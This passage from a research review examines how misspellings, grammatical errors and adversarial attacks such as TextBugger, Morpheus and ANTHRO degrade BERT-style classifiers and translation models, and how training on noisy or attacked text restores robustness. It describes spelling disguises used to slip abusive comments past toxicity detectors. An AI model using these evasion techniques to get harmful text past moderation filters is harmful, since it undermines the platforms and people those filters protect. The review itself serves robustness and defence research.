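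The comparison of defences therefore uses figures from the best pass. A developer who completed all ten passes and watched only clean accuracy would have ended up with a far less robust classifier without knowing it. On ToxiGen, however, accuracy on attacked texts stayed fairly steady for BERT and generally improved for RoBERTa.

The researchers attribute the collapse to the classifiers' heavy reliance on a single attention head. This is possible, but a change in how readily the classifiers labeled comments toxic could also produce large swings in accuracy, since most of the attacked comments were harmless. Measuring accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments after each pass would help decide between the two explanations.

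### Language models and noisy instructions

Research on larger language models has mostly used random noise instead of attacks, so it measures average-case accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 123,000 instructions with suitable responses. They made several versions of the training data, altering none, some or all of the instructions. Each altered instruction got one of six changes. One put a typo in a quarter of the words, and the other five removed, shuffled, replaced or inserted words.

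The table compares the MMLU scores of models trained only on clean instructions with those of models trained only on altered ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, altered test | Altered training, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 65.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
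| Llama, 70 billion | 78.1 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 85.8 | 80.5 | 80.6 |

Altering the test instructions lowered the models' scores by five to seven points. Training on altered instructions restored 1.4 of those points for the larger Llama model and half a point or less for the others. The smaller gains are within the typical variation between repeated runs. The larger Llama model also scored slightly higher on clean instructions after this training, 78.6 compared with 78.1.

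The largest gains appeared on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With all test instructions altered, the smaller Qwen model scored 50.6 after training on clean instructions and 54.8 after training on a mixture that was half altered. But it had scored 54.9 before any instruction training. In this case, noisy training seems to have kept instruction training from making the model more sensitive to noise, but it did not make the model more robust than it was at the start.

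Alajrami and colleagues also report results on school mathematics problems, but these are hard to interpret. The smaller Qwen model, trained on clean instructions, scored 80.6 on clean problems. Its score fell to 12.6 with a quarter of the instructions altered, then rose to 44.6 with all of them altered. More noise should not raise the score, and altering a quarter of the instructions cannot lower it by 68 points if the model still answers the rest as well as before. The scores look roughly as they would if the unaltered problems had been counted as wrong, so it is safest to leave them out.

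This experiment gives only weak evidence about misspellings. Only one-sixth of the alterations were misspellings, and no result covers misspellings alone. The experiment also altered only the instruction, not the material that came with it. In text classification, this would be like misspelling the question "Is this comment toxic?" but not the comment.

### When clean accuracy falls

Training on misspelled texts seldom reduces accuracy on clean text by much, as long as the labels are right. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) separates errors in the text from errors in the labels. It trained three language models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, corrupting 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data. For typing errors, a program changed a character in about 10% of the words in a review. For label errors, it switched the label to the opposite one and left the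 text unchanged. All tests used clean reviews. The table shows accuracy with 40% of the training data corrupted.

| Model | Clean training data | 40% with typos | 40% with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 90.9% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 94.2% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 94.1% | 85.1% |

Typos changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every rate. Wrong labels reduced Qwen2's accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Typos improved the sentiment classifiers' accuracy in only two of nine comparisons, although the paper suggests that they mostly improved performance across its tasks. These tests cannot show whether the typos made the models more robust, because none of the test reviews contained added errors.

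Accuracy did not always fall as the share of wrong labels rose. Llama-2 scored 91.6% with 20% of labels wrong, 95.1% with 30% and 85.1% with 40%. The rise at 30% is almost certainly an accident of a particular training run, which suggests that differences of a point or two in clean accuracy don't mean much either.

Attacks that change a text's meaning can make its label wrong. If a quarter of the training texts come from an attack, and one in five of those no longer fits its original label, the attack makes 5% of the training labels wrong. The results above suggest that this many random label errors would reduce accuracy only slightly. However, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT was robust to random label errors but much less robust to errors that depended on the text. Attacks produce text-dependent errors because they concentrate on the words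 that determine the label.

The results for the two versions of A2T fit this explanation on IMDB and the other three collections. Training on near-synonyms changed BERT's clean accuracy by about half a point or less, whereas training on words chosen by a language model lowered it on every collection, by as much as 2.4 points on SNLI.

Changes of meaning may also explain part of the drop on Jigsaw, where training on attacked texts reduced clean accuracy by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. If the attack inserts a real insult into a harmless comment and the training data still labels it harmless, the classifier learns to label insults harmless. If the attack removes the insult from a toxic comment and the label stays toxic, the classifier learns to label polite language toxic. RoBERTa mislabelled 16.4% of the clean comments, but only 7.9% of the clean comments were toxic, so more than half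 of its mistakes must have been harmless comments that it labelled toxic.

Wrong labels cannot fully explain the drop in clean accuracy on Jigsaw, because the same kind of attack and training did not reduce clean accuracy on ToxiGen. The researchers suggest that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on one or two attention heads, which the training disrupts, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on more heads. A simple way to estimate how many labels the attack made wrong would be to have readers label a sample of attacked texts from each dataset.

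## Grammatical errors: the damage and training against it

A spelling checker misses most grammatical errors because every word in the sentence is a real word. In "The ending are clever and moving", the verb does not agree with its subject, but each word appears many times in a classifier's training data. Other grammatical errors affect tense, articles, prepositions or word order. With such errors, BERT still receives whole, familiar tokens instead of the fragments that character-level errors produce, which may be why Moradi and Samwald found grammatical errors less harmful than misspellings.

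The review is still positive, so its label stays correct. In a task that compares two sentences, a grammatical error can more easily change the correct label. "The parcel arrived on Friday morning" implies "The parcel came on Friday". If a writer who confuses prepositions turns the second sentence into "The parcel came before Friday", the first sentence contradicts it, and the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction. The new sentence is also grammatical, so even a human reader may not suspect an error.

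### Errors from student essays

*On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (Yin, Long and colleagues, 2020) models its errors on the writing of non-native speakers. It uses NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from student essays in Singapore, with the errors marked and corrected. About 6% of the words contain a grammatical error.

The researchers chose eight common types of error. For articles, prepositions and linking words, they counted how often students wrote one word where another belonged. For the other five types, they used rules, such as switching a noun between singular and plural. For wrong word choices, they took ten synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The result is only partly hybrid noise, since students may never have made many of the errors it produces.

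One program inserted these errors into clean text at random, with each type as frequent as in the essays. Another searched for damaging errors, much as TextBugger does. It tried every permitted error, starting with the most important words, and altered at most 15% of the words.

Yin and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, ELMo and an older sentence encoder, InferSent, on four tasks: judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), natural language inference (MNLI), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and classifying sentiment (SST-2). Each cell gives the share of texts that the model labelled correctly at first but mislabelled after the change, first for random errors and then for errors chosen by the search.

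| Model | MRPC | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 6.5% / 53.4% | 8.3% / 36.5% | 4.8% / 44.9% | 5.8% / 43.4% |
| ELMo | 10.0% / 60.8% | 7.8% / 29.6% | 5.3% / 39.1% | 4.6% / 37.6% |
| BERT | 3.7% / 31.3% | 6.6% / 28.8% | 2.3% / 25.4% | 4.7% / 33.5% |
| RoBERTa | 3.0% / 20.5% | 5.7% / 20.7% | 1.9% / 19.8% | 3.5% / 31.1% |

The random program altered about 14% of the words, more than twice the rate in the essays, yet BERT changed its answer on fewer than 7% of the texts. The search altered 7–10% of the words and fooled BERT on at least a quarter of the texts. A more thorough search, which combined and mutated many altered versions at once, fooled BERT on 58.5% of the SST-2 sentences. The first figure in each cell matters more for non-native writers, who are not trying to fool the model.

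The models' scores are not strictly comparable, because the search attacked each model only on the texts it had labelled correctly. On SST-2 sentences that all the models got right, the search fooled RoBERTa 28.2% of the time, BERT 30.0% and ELMo 33.9%, so RoBERTa's advantage is small. It is larger on MRPC, where the search fooled RoBERTa 14.4% of the time, BERT 22.1% and ELMo 46.8%.

Some of the successful attacks also changed the meaning. Two of the researchers labelled 200 altered texts and their originals, and gave both versions the same label about 88% of the time.

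The next table shows how often each type of error appeared in successful attacks on BERT. The examples are invented.

| Error type | Example | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | "a mighty film" for "a powerful film" | 1,129 | 233 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "the actors plays well" | 538 | 83 |
| Article | "it is moving film" | 270 | 20 |
| Verb form | "it manages to surprising" | 231 | 26 |
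| Preposition | "bored at the plot" | 178 | 36 |
| Noun number | "two hour of fun" | 128 | 13 |
| Linking word | "slow and funny" for "slow but funny" | 70 | 25 |
| Word order | "a funny very film" | 62 | 28 |

Yin and colleagues call word choice the most harmful type of error, but these counts do not measure how harmful a single error is. The search could try ten synonyms for a word but only one alternative for an agreement error, so it had more chances to find a damaging synonym. Synonym replacement is also much the same as the word-replacement attacks described earlier. Since word choice made up 43% of the changes on MNLI and half of those on SST-2, the success rates in the first table probably overstate the damage from grammar alone.

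More surprisingly, agreement errors appeared four times as often as noun-number errors in successful attacks on MNLI and six times as often on SST-2, even though both kinds of error usually add or remove an "s".

### Detecting an error without being able to ignore it

These failures occur even though the models' internal representations contain information about grammatical errors. For each error type, Yin and colleagues took 10,000 sentences, put errors into half of them, and trained a small classifier to tell the two halves apart. Its only input was the output of one layer of the language model, which they kept fixed. With BERT's best layers, the classifier was right 87.8% of the time on average, compared with 64.7% with BERT's initial token vectors, which carry no context, and 50% for guessing. The two words that the classifier weighted most heavily included the error 79.3% of the time,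 although its training data did not mark where the errors were.

BERT's middle layers were generally the best at detecting errors. Agreement errors were the easiest to detect, at up to 95.3%, and word order errors the hardest, at up to 73.8%. Agreement errors also caused BERT to misclassify text more often than any other type except word choice. One possible explanation is that an agreement error changes the numbers BERT passes on, and a classifier trained on clean text has never learned that this change is irrelevant to the label.

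To test how an error affects the words around it, the researchers also hid single words near an error and had BERT predict them. When "this group of people" became "these group of people", the probability of "group" fell by 0.41, while the probabilities of the words on either side barely changed. Agreement errors mostly affected the word before the verb, which is often its subject.

Recent language models can also correct common errors when asked. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), every model tested scored at least 97% on 15 sentences with errors such as wrong articles and tenses. The set is tiny, though, and correcting a sentence is a different task from classifying it with the error left in.

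### Training on wrong word endings

Yin and colleagues tried adversarial training on one task, MRPC. They ran the search on training texts and added the altered texts to the training set. Adding even a small number raised BERT's accuracy on altered test pairs from 46% to 82%, with almost no change on the originals. They do not mention rerunning the search against the retrained model, so the 82% may only measure accuracy on pairs altered to fool the original model. The 46% is lower than the roughly 59% implied by their earlier figures, which suggests that they used different settings for this test.

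In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) did run fresh attacks. Their program, Morpheus, goes through a sentence and tries other inflected forms of each noun, verb and adjective, such as "returns" and "returned" for "return". It keeps the form that raises the model's loss most. It changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and a model that had answered "2018" now found no answer.

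Running Morpheus on a whole training set would have taken too long, so Tan and colleagues counted how often each kind of inflection appeared in successful attacks. They then made four copies of each training text, changing inflections at random in those proportions, and trained the already trained model further on the originals and the copies. This is closer to random-noise augmentation than to adversarial training, because they didn't check whether each copy fooled the model.

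They tested question answering and translation. Tan, Joty and colleagues applied the same training to a BERT classifier for natural language inference in a second paper, *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (2020). The table gives scores after one pass through the new training set.

| Model and task | Clean text, before → after | Attack before training | Old examples after training | Fresh attack after training |
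|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, question answering (F1) | 87.7 → 86.0 | 73.3 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Transformer, English–French translation (BLEU) | 43.2 → 39.8 | 20.6 | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| BERT, natural language inference (accuracy) | 83.6 → 83.9 | 59.8 | not reported | 75.8 |

The fresh attacks did only slightly more damage than the old examples, unlike the TextFooler attacks in the previous section. After three more passes, SpanBERT scored 87.1 on clean text and 84.7 under a fresh attack, so it had recovered most of what it lost.

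A likely reason is that Morpheus has few versions of a sentence to choose from. An English word usually has fewer than five inflected forms, so a sentence with six words to alter has at most about 4,000 versions. Allowing one misspelling in each of six eight-letter words would give about 50 trillion. Training can therefore cover a much larger share of the inflected versions, which leaves fewer new ones for a later attack to use.

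The figures for BERT come from sentence pairs in kinds of writing absent from its training data, which makes the 16-point recovery more impressive. For familiar kinds of writing, the paper reports 83.87% accuracy under attack and 83.86% on clean text. An attack that can leave a sentence unchanged should not raise accuracy, so the 83.87% may be a mistake.

The question-answering and translation scores may be slightly too high, because Tan and colleagues counted the inflections in the same data they used for testing. They also acknowledge that Morpheus finds errors that fool a model rather than the ones learners make, and that developers would have to repeat the training for every new dataset.

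### Inside a translation model

In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) examined what such training changes inside translation models rather than classifiers. They took sentences from European Parliament speeches, put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each where possible, and trained four translation models further on the result.

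The translation model NLLB scored 78.34 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, when translating clean English sentences into Spanish, and 77.60 when the sentences had wrong articles. After training on speeches with such errors, it scored 78.81 on clean sentences and 78.80 on faulty ones. Training on clean speeches instead raised both scores but left a gap of 0.68, so the errors in the training text, and not just the extra training on speeches, closed the gap.

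The researchers then followed the faulty word through the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. Over the first half of the encoder's layers, a small classifier became better at detecting the error. In later layers, the error became harder to detect, and the numbers representing the faulty word moved closer to those for the correct word. This convergence happened even without training on errors, partly because both words have the same neighbours. Training on errors reduced the distance almost to zero in most cases. These results are consistent with the encoder having in effect corrected the error.

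Some attention heads contributed more than others to this shift. For wrong articles in English, these heads attended mainly to adjectives and nouns, which help determine the right article. Training made the model rely more on these heads, especially in its later layers. BERT is also an encoder, so adversarial training may work similarly in a classifier, but Issam and colleagues did not test one.

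### Second-language English and large language models

Newer research has moved from single errors to whole styles of second-language writing. *Trans-EnV* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to rewrite test questions in 18 dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the system to imitate beginners with eight first languages, and added typos with the program that Zhao and colleagues had used.

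The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The fourth column is an average over the eight first languages, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Original | Typos in 7 of 10 words | Beginners' English, average | French speakers | Arabic speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 80.8% | 70.4% | 73.7% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 77.3% | 67.2% | 69.6% | 65.9% |
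| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.2% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 58.8% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69.2% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

Beginners' English hurt ChatGPT-5.2 three times as much as heavy typing errors did. All four models did best on text imitating French speakers, and results were worst or nearly worst on text imitating Arabic and Spanish speakers. On an instruction-following test, however, typos hurt every model more than second-language English did.

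The rewriting itself may account for part of the loss on MMLU. Stronger models usually cope better with damaged text, but ChatGPT-5.2 lost 15 points on beginners' English and the much smaller Qwen model lost 13. Such similar losses would be expected if some questions had lost information that no model could recover. Human reviewers in *Trans-EnV* judged more than 90% of the rewrites valid for all but one of the models that produced them. If 10% were unanswerable, that alone would lower ChatGPT-5.2's score by about six points. The rewrites also only imitate learners' English, and MMLU tests knowledge rather than comment classification.

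### Unequal errors and the word "noise"

Tan and colleagues, like Nguyen and Grieve, complain that technology built around standard writing serves many people badly. About two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak English as a second language, and many native speakers use a dialect.

Average accuracy can hide how much worse a classifier does for these writers. Suppose 90% of the comments on a website are in Standard English, and a toxicity detector mislabels 5% of those and 15% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94%. Training that cuts the 15% error rate to 8% would spare many writers a wrongly deleted comment, but it would raise overall accuracy only to 94.7%. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy separately for each group of writers.

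The type of mistake a model makes matters too. Tan and colleagues found that under attack, BERT lost 24 points on answerable questions if its training included unanswerable ones, and 10 points if it did not. The version trained with unanswerable questions tended to reply that there was no answer, so a learner who asked an answerable question might get no help.

Fairness is a strong reason to test for unequal treatment, but it does not show that training on artificial errors is the remedy. The sociolinguists' objection to the terms "error" and "noise" applies even more strongly to dialects, which have their own grammar. In African American English, "he be working" means he works regularly, which "he is working" does not convey.

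Morpheus also produces text quite different from a dialect, because it changes word endings wherever that does damage, whereas dialect speakers follow consistent rules. Tan and colleagues asked native speakers in the United States who might have written the altered questions. The respondents attributed only 12% to a native speaker, 75% to a second-language speaker or beginner, and 14% to no human at all. Changing word endings also cannot reproduce particles such as "lah" and "lor", which are common in Singapore English.

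In their second paper, Tan and colleagues found few labelled datasets in English dialects, so they measured how well BERT predicted hidden words in Singapore forum posts and interviews with African Americans, instead of how well it classified the texts. A direct test of classification would need texts written by dialect speakers and labelled by readers who know the dialect, since other readers may misjudge whether a text is rude or friendly.

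## Whether the gains carry over to text that people write online

Most of the gains on artificial errors come from experiments in which the same program, or a closely related one, misspelled both the training and test texts. People who write comments online make different errors. Researchers have trained models on one kind of error and tested them on text with less similar errors: other artificial errors, recorded human errors, or unaltered posts. In translation, the benefit shrinks as the test errors become less like the training errors, and it disappears on real Reddit posts. The results for toxicity detectors are better, but in most of those tests a program still added the unusual spellings to the comments.

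### From one artificial error to another

In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) trained programs to label each word with its part of speech and inflection, for example "plural noun". They damaged English sentences by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters at random, or scrambling the inner letters of every word. A program trained on clean text labelled about 95% of words correctly in clean sentences and about 80% in damaged ones. Training on one kind of damage raised accuracy on that kind to above 90%.

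Training on one kind of damage sometimes helped with others. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10%, presumably because scrambling is a more extreme form of swapping, but slightly lowered accuracy on text with replaced letters. Training on replaced letters helped with both swaps and scrambling. A program that trained on clean text and all three kinds of damage in rotation did well on all of them.

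The amount of noise mattered less than the kind. In a German version of the experiment, results varied little whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the letters in the training text were replaced. A developer who does not know how often users make mistakes can therefore choose a rough figure, but leaving out a common type of mistake may make the classifier less accurate.

Heigold and colleagues also trained German–English translation systems on a mixture of clean text and all three kinds of damaged text. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores before and after this training. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

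| Test text | System reading characters | System reading subword tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.7 → 30.6 | 31.6 → 30.4 |
| Swapped letters | 25.0 → 29.2 | 19.8 → 25.0 |
| Replaced letters | 21.7 → 27.1 | 16.1 → 22.5 |
| Scrambled words | 5.4 → 20.0 | 3.6 → 9.4 |

The character-level system regained 58–74% of the performance it had lost to each kind of damage, while the subword system regained only 21–44%. Most modern classifiers use subword tokens, so experiments on character-level systems may overstate how much noisy training would help these classifiers.

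In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested transfer more directly, on toxicity detection. They built Zéroe, a benchmark with ten ways of damaging text, and trained RoBERTa on nine before testing it on the tenth. Their programs chose words at random, so this was random-noise augmentation, although they call it adversarial training.

The next table shows AUC scores for the heaviest level of damage, where the target was to alter 80% of the words. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

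| Damage to the test comments | Ordinary training | Training on the other nine kinds | Training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Recorded human misspellings | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Respelling by sound | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Words run together | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Last letter missing | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
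| Inner letters shuffled | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Vowels missing | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| All letters shuffled | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Symbols inserted | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Training on other kinds of damage helped in nine of the ten cases. The exception was words missing their last letter, on which the model trained on a mixture of the other kinds scored 0.82. This looks like an accident of one training run, because models trained on any single one of those kinds scored at least 0.93 on such words.

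The retrained classifiers also did better on undamaged comments, so part of their improvement is not due to robustness. With neighbouring-key typos, the ordinary classifier's AUC fell 0.09 below its own result on clean text, and the retrained one's still fell 0.04. AUC depends only on how comments are ranked. If misspellings lower every comment's toxicity score by the same amount, AUC does not change, but a filter that removes everything above a fixed score will miss more toxic comments.

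### From artificial errors to recorded ones

Two studies of machine translation appear to disagree about whether training on artificial errors helps with human ones. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that it did not, but Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found that it did, in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*.

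Both groups translated talks from French, German and Czech into English, using models that build a vector for each word from its characters. Both also tested on hybrid noise from lists of recorded misspellings, though they called it natural noise.

Belinkov and Bisk replaced 40–51% of the test words with recorded misspellings, covering every word for which they had one. For training, they used four kinds of artificial error: one swap of letters per word, shuffled inner letters, fully shuffled letters, and one neighbouring-key typo per word. The table gives BLEU scores on the misspelled test sentences. On clean sentences, the models trained on clean text scored 42.5 for French, 34.8 for German and 26.0 for Czech.

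| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Artificial errors only (best result) | 18.7 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Recorded misspellings only | 36.0 | 34.6 | 21.6 |

Training on artificial errors barely helped, whereas training on recorded misspellings restored most of the lost quality. But the scores in the last row are probably higher than a developer could expect in practice, because Belinkov and Bisk used the same lists of misspellings for training and testing. The lists averaged fewer than three misspellings per word, and test words were about as likely to have appeared in the training text as when both texts were clean. The models had therefore already seen most of the misspellings in the test, which would not be true of a new writer's errors.

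Training only on recorded misspellings also lowered scores on clean text considerably, from 42.5 to 28.8 for French. Mixing in two kinds of artificial error reduced this loss. The French model trained on this mixture scored 37.0 on clean text and 31.8 on recorded misspellings.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained on milder noise. They left 60% of words unchanged and made one edit to each of the rest, choosing equally among swaps, drops, insertions and random replacements. They also generated new errors on every pass through the training text, whereas Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed set. The table shows their BLEU scores on recorded misspellings at three rates.

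| Language | Test words misspelled | Clean training | Training with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

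At the highest error rates, adversarial training restored half of the lost score for German, 28% for French and 21% for Czech. At the lowest rates, which are the closest to those Nguyen and Grieve found for common misspellings on Reddit, it changed the score by between −0.1 and +1.2 points. There was little to restore, because errors at those rates had lowered the ordinary models' scores by only one or two points.

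Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to dropped and inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had left out of their training noise. These edits change a word's length and shift the letters that follow, so a model that detects runs of letters has to handle the shift. To test this explanation, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with only one kind of edit, and with all but one. The score was 12.5 without added errors and 23.3 with all four kinds.

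| Edit | Score with only this edit | Score with the other three edits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insert | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Replace | 12.0 | 20.2 |

Dropped letters mattered most. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's analysis of about 40 of the German misspellings. The writer had left out a letter in 32% of them, and another 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem".

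The missing edits probably explain only part of the difference. Training on swaps alone raised the German score by 1.5 points in the later study but lowered it by 0.7 in the earlier one. Karpukhin and colleagues swapped letters in only 10% of the words for this test, while Belinkov and Bisk did so in every word of at least four letters. A model also needs correctly spelled words in its training data, and the heavier noise left only the short ones intact. The two groups also used different kinds of translation model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the amount of noise.

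In adversarial training with HotFlip, the only errors in the training examples were replaced letters. In these results, replacement was the only type of edit that did not help with recorded misspellings when used alone. HotFlip's gains against artificial errors are therefore weak evidence that it would help a classifier handle words in which people leave out letters.

Eger and Benz's benchmark provides some evidence on classification, because its recorded misspellings come from Belinkov and Bisk's lists. The toxicity detector trained on the other nine kinds of damage scored 0.96 on comments with recorded misspellings, the same as on clean ones. However, these misspellings had lowered the ordinary detector's score by only 0.03. Eger and Benz suggest that the training comments already contained many such errors. If so, training on real comments exposes a classifier to some natural noise even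 when no errors are added.

Recorded misspellings lowered accuracy much more in natural language inference, where the training sentences are cleaner. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 56.3% at the highest error rate. Training on the other nine kinds of damage raised it to 67.4%, recovering about a third of the loss, and training on recorded misspellings raised it to 84.1%. Training on neighbouring-key typos alone raised it to 69.5%, slightly more than the mixture of nine, whereas training on words without their last letter lowered it to 53.2%. Choosing suitable artificial errors can therefore matter more than including many kinds.

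### Unaltered Reddit posts

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts for translation. They added no errors to these posts, so all the noise in them was natural. Training with artificial errors had no clear effect. The BLEU score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French.

They call the finding preliminary because they tried only one mixture of errors, but they give good reasons to expect it. A spelling checker did not find an especially high rate of errors in MTNT. Its posts differ from ordinary training text mainly in other ways, such as new words and names, borrowings from other languages, unusual grammar and emoticons. Many of the unusual spellings are also far from the standard form, such as the French "catho" for "catholique", which a program that changes one letter per word cannot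 produce.

Text classifiers may not face quite the same problem. A translation system has to handle every word of a post, including slang, whereas a toxicity detector may need to recognise only one insult. If the writer has misspelled that insult, training on misspellings could help even when the post is unusual mostly for other reasons. Of the classification experiments described earlier, Xu and colleagues' test on photographed handwriting comes closest to this situation because nobody inserted the errors deliberately, though they did not come from people's spelling.

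### Spellings collected from abusive comments

Interest in how toxicity detectors handle deliberate misspellings grew after Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021. This test collection has about 3,700 short English texts, some with digits in place of letters or other unusual spellings. BERT and two commercial systems all had difficulty with these spellings. HateCheck tested models that are now several years old and did not retrain them, so its results are now mainly a record of the problem.

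Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, built an attack from spellings that people had used. Their program, ANTHRO, searched more than 18 million sentences, many from abusive comments, and collected over 600,000 unusual spellings. It groups words by how they sound and treats similar-looking characters as equivalent, so it can match "demokRATs" to "democrats". The attack works much like TextBugger but takes its replacements from this collection.

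People rarely or never use many of the misspellings that other attacks produce. Le and colleagues generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million comments on news articles. They found 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and 55.7% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO had an advantage in this comparison because one of its sources was a collection of hateful comments on online news. Still, a developer who trains on TextBugger's variants spends much of the effort on spellings that few users will type.

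For the defence, Le and colleagues collected spellings from 34 million news comments. The attacker's spellings came from different texts, although some spellings will have appeared in both. They used the news-comment spellings to attack a BERT classifier, added the resulting examples to its training data in equal proportion to the originals, and trained it further. The table shows how often ANTHRO made BERT label an abusive text harmless.

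| Classifier | Toxic comments | Hate speech | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 82% | 71% |
| BERT after adversarial training | 41% | 30% | 35% |

This is among the most relevant evidence for adversarial training because it tests the method on spellings people have used, with an attacker choosing the most damaging ones. The training cut the attack's success rate roughly in half. It helped much less when the attacker could also use TextBugger's edits, lowering the success rate from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying.

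Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to real comments. A program still decided which words to respell, so this was hybrid noise. The attack also allowed only spellings within one letter of the standard word, ignoring capitals. This permitted "demokRATs" but excluded abbreviations such as "catho" and words lengthened by more than one letter, such as "dirrrty".

Le and colleagues also tried a milder test, in which a program respelled random words in 200 toxic comments rather than the most damaging ones. Google's Perspective fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of each comment was respelled, and to 0.82 when half was. The retrained BERT's score stayed fairly steady. Le and colleagues call these scores precision, which normally means the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Since every test comment was toxic, the scores are more likely the share that each system caught.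 BERT had the advantage of training on comments from the same collection as the test comments.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used ANTHRO's spellings to build a human-checked test set. They took comments from the Jigsaw collection, used BERT to find the most important word in each, and replaced it with a spelling that someone had used online. Crowd workers first identified the altered word and then judged whether the spelling was good. Of 2,120 altered sentences, 1,339 passed these checks. They report that such spellings still reduce the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective.

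The workers most often accepted sentences in which capitals add a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans", keeping 88.8% of them. They rejected more than 30% of the sentences with missing letters or special characters. A spelling that makes sense in its original comment can be puzzling in another, and ANTHRO can make this worse because it matches words by sound. Ye and colleagues point out that it treats "maim" and "mam" as spellings of the same word.

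NoisyHate is also cleaner than the comments it came from. Before inserting the unusual spellings, Ye and colleagues removed special characters and discarded sentences with non-standard words. They also increased the share of rare types of spelling so that common ones would not dominate. A classifier's score on NoisyHate therefore measures how it handles one unusual spelling in an otherwise clean sentence, not how accurate it would be on a website's actual comments.

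### Disguised toxicity in Korean

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, found a larger benefit, but their test set closely resembled the training data. They built their dataset, KOTOX, from 2,294 pairs of neutral and toxic Korean sentences. They generated the disguised versions with a program rather than collecting them from toxic posts. The program applied rules that experts in Korean linguistics wrote, based on patterns they found in disguised text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com.

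The rules fall into five groups. One changes a word's spelling but keeps its sound, and another substitutes similar-looking symbols, much as an English speaker might write "h@te sp33ch". The other three switch to another script or language, reorder syllables and spaces, or insert symbols and emojis. The program applied two, three or four kinds of change to each pair, so the text is often altered more than a single misspelling would alter it.

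Lee and colleagues then trained three toxicity detectors on the plain sentences, the disguised ones or both. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score on plain sentences, then on disguised ones.

| Model | Trained on plain text | Trained on disguised text | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 / 65.9 | 77.2 / 71.7 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
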